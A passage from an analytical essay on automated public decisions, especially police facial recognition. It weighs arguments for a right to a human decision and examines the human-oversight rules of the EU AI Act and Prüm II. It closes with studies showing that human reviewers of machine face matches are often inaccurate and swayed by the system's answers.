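Huq replies that officials generalise too, and that software can use individual facts if someone supplies them. General rules are often fair, as with compulsory seat belts. Discretion can also lead officials to treat similar people very differently. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, repeats an example from the behavioural scientists Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in which American judges received asylum cases at random and one admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. Tasioulas answers that departing from a rule is not arbitrary when there is a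 good reason for it. This is right, but it helps an applicant only if the judges recognise good reasons, and the 83-point gap suggests that some do not.

Huq concedes that statistical evidence suits predictions better than findings about what someone did. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet from that statistic that the screen is blue now, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. Had the screen been red, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have bet on blue. If the state punishes people on the basis of statistics that would be the same whatever they did, the punishment gives them no reason to obey the law. Huq sets the point aside, partly because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions.

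Face matching is not a prediction, so that reason does not apply. Even so, a match is more like the friend's glance than the owner's bet, because it depends on this person's face, and most other passers-by would have produced a lower score. A twin can cause a false match, just as poor light can cause a friend to make a mistake, but the match is still evidence about an individual. Individual justice therefore gives little reason to object to the comparison itself. It matters much more when an officer then decides whether this person's circumstances justify detaining them.

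### Answerability and reciprocity

Tasioulas considers software that replaces appeal judges and asks what would be lost even if it gave the same rulings. His argument rests on an idea of what the rule of law is for:

1. The rule of law respects people as able to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. To show that respect fully, an official must decide as the law requires because the law requires it, give the reasons that actually led to the decision, and answer for it.
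3. Current AI systems cannot commit themselves to the law or answer for a decision.
4. Replacing officials with them therefore loses something of value, even when the results are the same.

A decision has to rest on relevant reasons. In a well-known experiment, software that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the pictures, which could lead it to the right answer but is not what makes an animal a wolf. Tasioulas argues that having a second program write a justification afterwards does not help, because that justification played no part in the decision.

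The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects the idea that the process matters in itself. He thinks it is enough if an AI judge's opinions persuade a panel of experts at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that litigants who lose can still value having a judge who takes responsibility for the ruling. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The offenders' preference is evidence that answerability matters to people, but it does not settle how many extra errors are worth accepting for it.

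Huq raises a different objection, that officials often act without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street without explanation, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals without saying why. Software designers apply their reasons earlier, when they choose the system's purpose and data. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks officials always explain themselves, but an unexplained street stop is a poor standard to aim for. Tasioulas accepts that designers and deployers are responsible for a system, but he distinguishes their general responsibility to everyone it affects from an official's responsibility to one person for one decision. He also accepts that better results could outweigh the loss, so his argument identifies a drawback of automation but does not establish a right to a human decision.

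Reciprocity is a related value. For Tasioulas, it exists when officials and citizens guide themselves by the same law and recognise each other as able to do so. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give the idea a more demanding form:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or lose its liberty.
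3. A machine should therefore not judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the jury, whose members could one day be defendants. In policing, the roles may be reversible only in theory. An officer could trigger a false alert, but most of the people falsely flagged in London were Black, and an officer who has never faced such a stop may find it hard to imagine being the person stopped. The argument also applies to judging people, not to every step that leads to a judgment. A laboratory technician who compares two fingerprints does not judge the suspect, so having a machine make the comparison would make little difference to the suspect's standing as a citizen.

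### Bearing the moral weight

Appeals to dignity are often vague, and Huq refuses to rely on the word without a supporting theory. The philosopher Susienka supplies one in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She begins with recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as moral agents.

1. Everyone deserves recognition respect.
2. When officials with duties to a person make a life-changing decision about them, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision, aware of what it will mean for that person.
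3. An AI system cannot do this, and an official who merely reports its output has not done it.
4. Leaving such decisions to AI therefore fails to respect the person, even when the result is correct.

Susienka calls the act of endorsing a decision "bearing the moral weight." Her examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to particular people. A police officer who detains someone plausibly acquires such duties by taking control of that person. She adds that officials who hand these decisions over to automated systems also harm themselves, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility. A public that hands over enough decisions may stop asking whether its laws are right.

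The obvious objection, which draws on Huq's remarks about humiliation, is that a human decision may convey contempt if the official is hostile or hurried. Susienka can answer that an official's failure to fulfil a duty doesn't show that there is no duty. This defends the principle, but someone who expects contempt may still reasonably prefer the machine. Susienka accepts this, and would let people who have suffered biased treatment have an AI judge if they want one. Her argument therefore supports a right that the person can waive better than it supports a rule imposed on everyone.

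She is less sympathetic to the common proposal that a human should supervise the machine and override its mistakes. Supervisors may hesitate to intervene, and their main role may end up being to take the blame when something goes wrong. She also doubts that people feel much responsibility for a result just because they signed it off. US immigration officials have reportedly described a face match as "definitive". If she is right, an agent who treats a match that way and detains someone because of it has not really taken responsibility for the decision, even though a human made the arrest.

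Her argument is weaker against the match itself. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and claims that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. But if 99.5% of a system's alerts are correct, an alert is good evidence about the person who triggered it. She is more convincing when she writes that people deserve a judgment about their own case, but deciding whether two photographs show the same woman is only a small part of such a judgment.

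Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although he rejects it. Huq does share some of her doubts about automation. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, now and for the foreseeable future. He bases this limit on what the technology can do, so it would change if the technology improved enough. Susienka doubts that AI could ever bear the weight of such decisions, and even if it could, she would question whether people should hand them over.

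### Effects on society

Human decisions may also have benefits beyond the individual case:

1. Machines make it cheap to use state power, and their use may concentrate that power.
2. Requiring a human decision slows officials down and gives someone a chance to question the system.
3. People should therefore have a right to a human decision.

Huq accepts that slowing the state down can be useful. If a human role reduced the use of armed drones without seriously harming a war effort, he thinks there might be a duty to keep it. He also considers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the value of leaving officials room to develop the law. But he objects to using an individual right for these purposes, because it would depend on scattered people with little power choosing to exercise it. He argues that audits and direct limits on powerful organisations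 would address the problem more reliably.

In live facial recognition, requiring an officer to decide on each alert limits the number of stops but hardly affects the number of scans. Almost everyone who passes the cameras triggers no alert and so has no decision to contest. Whoever authorises the system has to address any objection to the scanning itself, and Ben Green's case for institutional oversight takes this approach.

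### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. His meaning of "well-calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain.

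For face matching, such a right might require a police force to test its software at the threshold and watchlist size it actually uses, and to correct large differences between groups. It would have real force if courts looked beyond averages, which can hide differences like the one for Black women in the Corsight test. But the right would protect people in general better than it would protect any one person. A well-tested system still makes mistakes, and learning that it met the standard doesn't help someone it has wrongly matched, who also needs a way to correct the match.

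The administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese supports Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that the aim should be better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that some people already prefer automation, and that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. This is weak evidence about policing, because an eBay customer who dislikes the tool can shop elsewhere, and those who return may just be frequent users. His point about delay is more relevant, since an applicant who has waited years for an official's decision may well prefer a prompt one from a machine.

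Lobel (2023), in *The Law of AI for Good*, goes further. She argues that regulators should compare AI with the human decisions it would replace, and that a right to an automated decision should complement the right to a human one. In its strongest form, her case becomes a duty to automate:

1. Public bodies should use the procedure that causes the least harm.
2. For some tasks, a machine alone causes less harm than a human, or than a human and a machine together.
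3. For those tasks, public bodies should automate the decision and keep humans out of it.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the comparison in the second step. They accept that human decisions can be very bad but argue that this does not show a machine would do better, because machines decide differently. Machines, they say, give more weight to what can be expressed in numbers, while decisions about people often involve moral and emotional considerations that cannot. This argument is weaker where the task is measurement. Software can express the resemblance between two faces as a number and lose little of moral importance, but it may lose a great deal if it does the same with a person's need for liberty or the effect of an arrest on their children.

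### Deciding who someone is and what to do

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be right and may not care whether a doctor or a machine made it, but a defendant has reason to care who passes sentence, even if a machine would be less biased. Identification involves both kinds of decision. Whether someone is the same person has a correct answer, like the diagnosis, while whether to detain them calls for judgment about what the law allows and what the situation requires.

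Whether two pictures show the same person is a question of fact, but how sure an officer must be before acting on a match depends on the consequences. A resemblance strong enough to justify questioning someone may not justify handcuffing them. Setting the threshold for action is therefore a normative decision, and under Huq's own limit a human should make it.

Suppose software could determine without error whether two pictures show the same person, and it matched a passer-by to a woman named in a warrant. A human reviewer could introduce mistakes but not correct any, and the woman could say nothing true to show she was someone else. The arguments from accuracy and participation would therefore not support reviewing the match.

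There would still be much to decide. A court might have withdrawn the warrant that morning. The woman might be on her way to hand herself in, or have a small child with her. Real systems already produce such cases. Mobile Fortify, for example, can match the right person to a record with the wrong immigration status. Individual justice, answerability and the moral weight of detention are still reasons for a human to decide what to do.

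But if the law requires an arrest whenever the warrant is valid, and the software can check this too, Huq would see little for a human to add, because the law has already settled which facts matter. Tasioulas and Susienka would still want someone to take responsibility for applying the law to this woman. Their case is strongest here in one respect, because it does not depend on finding a mistake, but they also have to justify employing an official who never changes the result. That seems justified for an arrest, but it is hard to justify for opening a passport gate.

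Perfectly accurate identification would make surveillance a worse problem, because a state could follow people's movements far more effectively than with software that sometimes failed. A right to a human decision would not help the people being followed unless the state also made a decision about them.

Suppose that identification software wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons, and a human examiner does so once in 100. A man whom the software has matched to a suspect demands that the examiner decide instead.

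If he is innocent and the examiner replaces the software, he accepts ten times the risk of a mistaken match. Perhaps he should be free to do so, just as American defendants may represent themselves even when a lawyer would do better. But the examiner's errors also affect other people. A guilty man gains from any weakness in recognising him, so he has a particular reason to ask for the examiner. Huq's worry about undeserving appeals is persuasive here, and the man has no good claim to replace the better method with the worse one.

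A suspect has a better claim to human review in addition to the software than instead of it. If the police may detain him only when the software and the examiner both report a match, the risk of a mistake can be no higher than the software's one in 1,000. It would fall to one in 100,000 if their errors were completely independent, but they will not be, because a close lookalike can fool both. Even so, a reviewer who is less accurate than the software can protect an innocent person by rejecting a false match. Requiring both to agree also lets more suspects go free. If the software misses one true match in 1,000 and the examiner one in 100, together they miss about 1.1%.

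When a benefit claimant must match their own photograph to receive a payment, the harm comes from a failed match rather than a false one. An examiner who can accept the claimant after the software has refused them protects against this harm, but a few more impostors will also be paid. In both cases, the human should be able to correct the error that hurts the person, and the public body has to decide how much of the opposite error it can tolerate.

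### What each argument supports

The table separates a check on the match from a decision about what to do with the person.

| Argument | Human review of the match | Human decision about the action |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, if the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause | Only if humans make better decisions about the action |
| Taking part to correct an error | Yes, where no machine can check the person's evidence | Yes, if the person has facts that bear on the action |
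| Taking part for its own sake | Weak support | Some support, but not enough for a general right |
| Individual justice | No | Yes, where the law leaves room for judgment |
| Answerability and reciprocity | No | Yes, though better results may outweigh them |
| Moral weight | No | Yes, for decisions about life and liberty |
| Limiting state power | No; supports control over the whole system | No; supports control over the whole system |
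| Well-calibrated machine decision | No; supports testing and correction | No, but Huq reserves normative decisions for humans |
| Duty to automate | No, if review adds more harm than it prevents | No, but the duty is hard to defend where values conflict |

With the software now in use, the official who decides what action to take also has to be free to doubt the match. Otherwise, a wrong match would leave the official deciding how to treat a wanted man when the person in front of them is someone else.

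## What counts as meaningful human review

An official who is free to reject a match may still lack the information or time to judge it. A constable may see only a small, blurred picture of the wanted man, while a trained examiner with excellent pictures may have forty more searches to finish that morning. In both cases, the log will still record that a human reviewed the match.

Meaningful review depends on five conditions. The reviewer needs the competence to compare two strangers' faces and to know roughly how often the system errs. They need information, including both pictures at a usable size, the age of the stored picture and, if the person is present, any documents that person produces. They need time to look. They need authority, so that a rejection ends the matter unless new evidence turns up, and does not count against them at work. They need enough independence to reach their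 own view instead of endorsing one already on the screen. Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another, so even an expert examiner is only giving advice if investigators may ignore a rejection.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer can intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of their own conduct, and intends to do the job properly. The last two conditions are useful additions, because an officer at the end of a night shift, or one whose force rewards arrests, may meet the first two and still approve a bad match. The list does not include independence as a separate condition, but it matters a good deal in face recognition, because the software picks similar-looking faces for the reviewer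 to compare.

In workshops, Faas and colleagues also gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. An exam board might accept selective checking, but it suits police work badly because every match concerns a different person and a lookalike can score as high as the right person. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for interface design and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

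### Being present and being able to intervene

Public bodies and suppliers often say that a system has a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without showing that the human changes anything. They trace some of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". Keeping a friend in the loop means passing on news without expecting action, whereas a control loop in engineering carries instructions back to the machine. An officer who receives an alert is in the loop in the first sense. To establish more than that, Wilson and colleagues would ask what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. For police matches, the evidence would be the share of wrong matches that reviewers reject, but London's ten false alerts are a small sample.

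*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loop metaphor with a causal distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent, change or override them. If the person does nothing, a computer that needs approval does not act, while one that only allows a limited time for a veto goes ahead.

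A person whose approval is required provides no oversight if they simply click "approve" on every case. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. In their view, automatic approval can satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act calls for effective oversight and so may protect people better.

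An alert supervisor who can veto decisions protects people better than a careless reviewer who must approve them first. But if neither looks at the cases at all, requiring approval is safer, because nobody can be stopped until someone gives it. A supervisor who could veto the decisions of Michigan's fraud software but never looked at them would have changed nothing.

In live facial recognition, the human's role depends on the process being considered. The cameras produce alerts without human help, but a stop takes place only if an officer walks over, so the officer is a gate for the stop. Whoever can halt the cameras or take a picture off the watchlist holds the switch, and can catch errors that officers on the pavement are likely to miss. If the volunteer who repeatedly triggered false alerts in the Corsight test had walked through a real deployment, several officers might each have seen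 one plausible alert, while a supervisor following the whole deployment could have noticed the pattern.

What a supervisor can do depends on when they act. Baum and Laux distinguish between limits set in advance, intervention as events unfold, and periodic review. Reading the logs every week may improve the next week's deployment, and a higher threshold may prevent some false alerts, but neither frees someone officers are already holding.

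The same officer often has to act on an identification system's alerts and watch for its failures. Baum and Laux warn that people who run a process may lack the distance to oversee it, and suggest having a separate overseer at a higher level look at patterns across many decisions. They also suggest designing the system to show reviewers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

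### Five abilities in the AI Act

The AI Act treats both live and retrospective remote biometric identification as high-risk, according to *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), by the digital rights network EDRi. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act describes these in terms that fit any high-risk system, so their meaning for someone reviewing a face match has to be worked out.

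(a) The reviewer needs to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. This requires knowing the error rates, including those for different groups, at the threshold and watchlist length in use. An overall accuracy figure is not enough. Monitoring includes noticing when one watchlist picture keeps producing alerts for people who are plainly not the person in it.

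Requirement (b), to remain aware of automation bias, is modest because a person can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. A police force might argue that one training slide satisfies it. Experience on the street also works against the training, since an officer whose alerts are nearly all correct could go months without seeing a reason to doubt one.

(c) The reviewer must interpret the output correctly. A similarity score is not a probability, and the first face on a candidate list produced without a threshold is not necessarily a match. A screen that shows the threshold beside the score and warns when the image is poor would help.

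(d) The reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An officer in the street might do this by letting a passer-by go. An operator who has searched a database must be able to report that nobody on the list is the person sought. Reversing an output is harder, because by the time someone discovers the mistake, an investigator may have put the match in a case file and the photograph in a line-up. The correction then has to reach everyone who received the match.

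Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses this fourth ability, arguing that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, reports a similar position on a related question in the Commission's draft guidelines, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. A working "reject" button is not enough to show that a reviewer has this ability. US immigration agents were reportedly told to treat a match as "definitive", and agents given that instruction could press such a button but would have little reason to think they should. A European force could create the same problem by giving a similar instruction in an internal memo.

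(e) Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. With live cameras, a safe halt should include withdrawing alerts that officers have received but not yet acted on. A database search finishes too quickly for a stop button to help, so the useful power is to suspend further searches, much as Essex Police paused its deployments.

The five do not include time or independence from the system's answer. The paragraph is also mainly about how the supplier builds and delivers the system. As Bauer summarises it, Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. A police force could therefore buy a well-designed system, train its operators, and give them only 15 seconds per match. That would be hard to reconcile with the general demand for effective oversight, but an inspector would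 not find it from the paperwork alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works, and such a force would probably pass a checklist.

### Two people must confirm

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification. Before a deployer acts on an identification or bases a decision on it, two or more people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and each of them must be competent, trained and authorised to do so. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, so for face recognition the Act requires human confirmation before any action or decision, as well as people who can intervene.

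The rule covers any action, so it is wider than the Act's bans on decisions with an adverse legal effect. Walking up to someone and questioning them is an action, even if the person is free to leave. The recital behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for it. It also says that the two people may belong to the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator.

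The word "separately" is difficult to interpret. At a minimum, it means that each person must look at the match. It ought to mean more, because a colleague who sees "confirmed" beside a picture is partly reviewing the first person's answer. But the Act does not expressly require either of them to work without knowing what the other decided. Experiments can test whether a second reviewer reduces errors in practice.

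A larger difficulty is that the two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". These are the fields in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

On a narrow reading of the exception, two people must confirm every police match until a legislature has considered the requirement and found it disproportionate for a particular kind of use. This reading gives a purpose to the words about disproportion, which would be redundant if the exception covered all policing automatically. The Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, also supports it by referring to "specific law enforcement or border control scenarios". EDRi argues that the Act already prohibits remote biometric identification by anyone other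 than the police. If that is right, the two-person rule would apply to almost nobody if all police use were exempt.

The exception does not specify what form the law must take or require case-by-case decisions. On a broad reading, a country may therefore lift the requirement for all police use at once, through a law that does not mention the requirement by name. For example, a statute that prescribes one trained reviewer would imply that the legislature considered two excessive.

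The narrow reading fits the wording better, because considering something disproportionate means making a judgement about it. But this reading may still give little protection, since a parliament could make that judgement for every police force in one sentence, and people who objected would have to persuade a court that the sentence was wrong.

It is also unclear whether the exception removes only the requirement for a second person or the whole duty to verify before acting. If the whole duty goes, the five abilities in paragraph 4 are still required, and the bans on deciding solely on the system's output still apply. The answer also affects the records, because the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to log the period of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result "as referred to in Article 14(5)".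 A force exempt from Article 14(5) could argue that it has no such people to name.

### From December 2027

According to Bauer, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the starting date a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the class of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification.

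According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Besides the two-person rule, those sections contain the logging duty and Article 26, which includes a ban on police decisions based solely on a search of recorded images. The equivalent ban for live systems, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore restricts police from acting on a live alert alone but not on a match from recorded CCTV alone, although the Law Enforcement Directive applies to both.

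Certain large EU databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if they were in service before 2 August 2027, according to the transitional article reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The same article limits how the Act applies to other high-risk systems already in use when the new duties begin.

### Human steps in a cross-border search

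*Regulation (EU) 2024/982* (2024), usually called Prüm II, sets out a more detailed model of review. It lets police in one member state search the biometric records of others. An officer in Lisbon, for example, could submit a suspect's picture to a central router, which sends it to national databases across the EU. The search must be part of an individual case, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison.

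The preamble lists four decisions a human should make: whether to launch the search, whether to confirm a match, whether to request the person's details, and whether to release them. The search itself runs automatically, and the router sends back the matching faces, ranked if the searching country wishes. If Lisbon wants to pursue a match, at least one qualified member of staff must review it manually. Lisbon then sends a description of the facts and the offence. The country holding the record supplies the name, date of birth and other details only after receiving that description, normally within 48 hours, or longer if its law requires a judge's permission. A human must decide whether to release them.

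This order has a considerable advantage because the reviewer compares faces without seeing the name and criminal history that might make a weak resemblance look convincing. Those details are missing because the pictures that countries make searchable must not carry data that directly identifies the person. Mobile Fortify, by contrast, shows the picture and the personal details together. The Prüm reviewer is still not wholly independent of the software, because they may see how it ranked the candidates.

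The official who releases the details does not recheck the match. For faces, that official's country uses the case description to assess whether the request is proportionate, and relies on the searching country's view that the pictures show the same person. For DNA, either country may confirm the match. The article on faces sets no standards for a reviewer's qualifications, how long the review should take, or how sure the reviewer must be. The human steps govern the exchange of data, so they end when the name arrives in Lisbon, before anyone has decided whether to arrest that person.

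Prüm II also bears on the dispute about the AI Act's exception. If these searches count as remote biometric identification, a supporter of the broad reading could argue that EU law already treats requiring two reviewers as disproportionate, because Prüm II requires only "at least one". The reply is that "at least one" leaves room for two, and that the legislators adopted Prüm II in March 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force, so they can hardly have been rejecting its two-reviewer requirement.

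Prüm II requires countries to record why they made each search, including the case it belongs to and whether it concerns a suspect, a victim or a missing person. Separate logs show when the request and reply took place and which databases supplied the reply. The articles on these records do not require countries to record who confirmed a match or why. Countries must erase the records after three years unless they are still needed for a monitoring procedure that has already begun. Someone who learns in the fourth year that a false match led to their arrest may therefore find that the records have been erased.

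| Human role | Who | When | Power | Required record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | People assigned by the deployer | While the system is in use | Disregard, override or reverse the output; stop the system | Period of use, database searched, input that led to a match |
| AI Act, confirmation of an identification | At least two competent, trained people with authority | Before any action or decision | Block the action by not confirming | The same, plus who verified the result |
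| AI Act, where the police and border exception applies | Unclear whether one verifier or none | Unclear | The general oversight powers remain | Unclear whether it must name a verifier |
| Prüm II, confirmation of a face match | At least one qualified member of staff in the searching country | Before that country receives the person's details | Block the exchange by not confirming | Reason for the search; times and databases; no reviewer's name |
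| Prüm II, release of the details | A human in the country that holds the record | After confirmation, normally within 48 hours | Decide whether to release the details | Times of request and reply; no official's name |

None of the records in the table has to show what the reviewer saw, how long they looked at it, or how often they rejected the system's result. A public body that wanted to know whether its reviewers were examining results before approving them would have to collect this information voluntarily.

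### One match, handled twice

In a hypothetical case, a doorbell camera films a woman stealing a parcel at dusk. Police search their custody photographs for a match, and the software ranks Dana first among the candidates. Dana was at work that evening, but she looks like the thief.

In one version, the operator's screen shows Dana's name, an earlier arrest for shoplifting, and the words "high similarity". He has a queue of searches and about 15 seconds for this one. Both images show a dark-haired woman of around thirty, so he presses "confirm". A colleague receives the match already marked as confirmed, and she confirms it too. Both have completed their training and both were entitled to refuse. The log names them, so the force can say that two competent people verified the identification, though it would find it hard to show that they did so independently. An investigator then puts Dana's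 photograph in a line-up.

In the other version, the software and the list are the same. The two operators receive the pictures and the original video, but not Dana's name, her record or the software's score, and neither can see the other's answer. The custody photograph is six years old, which could explain a difference in weight, but one operator finds a frame in which the thief turns her head and her ear is clearly a different shape from Dana's. He rejects the match. His colleague thinks the picture is too dark to judge and writes that she cannot tell. The system then shows them the software's score, which is high, but neither changes their answer. Under the force's rules, a candidate goes forward only if both operators confirm the match, so the investigator never receives Dana's name.

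The second version took twenty minutes of two people's time for one stolen parcel, and it depended on a single good frame and an operator who went looking for it. Without that frame, he might have confirmed the match, and only his colleague's doubt would have kept Dana out of the line-up. That doubt would have kept her out even if she had been the thief.

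## How well people check a machine's match

A reviewer with good pictures, enough time and the authority to reject a match can still get the answer wrong. People recognise their friends even in bad photographs, but they are much worse at deciding whether two pictures of strangers show the same person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person gets 20% to 30% of such comparisons wrong, even in favourable laboratory conditions. Checking a police match is often harder, because software has picked out the faces most likely to be confused with the person being sought.

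### Why the software's candidates are hard to check

If the person in the picture is not in the database, every candidate is a lookalike. A larger database is likely to contain closer lookalikes, which make the reviewer's job harder.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how much harder this is. They modelled their test on the Australian passport office, where software compares each new application with existing passports to find applicants who already hold one under another name. The software came from Cognitec, which also supplied the search tool for the UK's Police National Database. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants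 had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students had no time limit. They judged 45% of the lists correctly for adult applicants, 41% for teenagers and young adults, and 39% for children. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and included people who did this work professionally.

| Participants | Number | Lists answered correctly |
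|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who use the software in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The applicant was missing from half of the lists, so someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. They would have outscored the average passport officer without catching any fraud. Years of service made no difference to accuracy, but individual passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%, so accuracy depends heavily on who does the checking.

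Ageing explains some of the errors, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. But participants also often picked someone from a list that did not include the applicant, which ageing cannot explain. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the lookalikes on the list. In an older experiment they cite, people selected the non-matching faces for the line-ups by hand from a much smaller set, and participants made errors on about 30% of the line-ups.

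A side result is consistent with this. Participants did slightly better with applicants who were not white (52%) than with white applicants (48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers did not set out to test this, so it is only a possible explanation.

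The lists showed no names or scores, and the faces appeared in random order, so reviewers made these errors without any pressure to agree with the machine. White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark accuracy to estimate how well software and reviewer perform together, but that rule depends on the mix of lists in their test. Real fraud is rare, at perhaps one application in 400, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

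### What a displayed result does to judgement

A police reviewer usually knows that the software has reported a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of knowing this. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person twice, and analysed the answers of the 343 who correctly judged two extra, easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", attributed to a computer in some booklets and to a human in others. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels were given one label and half were given the opposite, so the labels provided no evidence of the right answer.

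The labels influenced volunteers' decisions. Volunteers who saw no label mistook 19% of the different-person pairs for the same person. The figure was 25% when the label read "same person" and 17% when it read "different people". Volunteers recognised 72% of the same-person pairs with the "same person" label and 66% with the "different people" label. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the labels helped on some pairs and hurt on others. But when the police wrongly match someone, the reviewer always sees the "same person" label, so the influence always works against the person matched.

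The volunteers might have looked less carefully once they had an answer, or they might have looked just as carefully but needed less resemblance to say "same". Howard and colleagues tested these explanations using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they require before answering. The volunteers' ability to tell the pairs apart did not change detectably, but the resemblance they required changed by as much as the step from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to one person. Telling reviewers to concentrate may therefore do little good, since inattention was apparently not the problem.

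It also made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%). Seeing a colleague's answer can therefore influence a second reviewer in the same way that seeing the software's answer can influence the first.

In police work, a software match is real evidence, and a sensible person would take it into account. But if a reviewer answers "same" partly because the software reported a match, that answer is not separate evidence, and an investigator who relies on both counts the software's result twice.

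People also find it harder to reject a wrong answer than to get the answer right unaided. Fysh and Bindemann showed this in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). When the label gave no answer, participants correctly said that two pictures showed different people between 40% and 69% of the time, depending on the experiment. They generally did worse when the label gave a wrong answer. Hua and colleagues add that participants in that study followed the labels even when they were told not to.

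In Hua and colleagues' own experiment, 129 participants recruited online saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time. With its help, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below what they would have achieved by accepting all of the system's answers.

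On accuracy alone, this would be an argument for leaving the human out. A reviewer is useful when the system is wrong, but the participants did badly in those cases. The software had made no mistakes on these faces, so the researchers reversed its answer on the six pairs closest to its threshold. On those pairs, seeing the system's answer cut participants' accuracy by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces. When participants described their own answer as a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong.

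The experiment's design probably made participants worse at checking the system's answers, because the faces were gone before the system answered, whereas a police operator can look again. The six reversed answers were too few to show whether hurried people accept more of a system's errors, although shorter viewing times did make participants rely on the system more.

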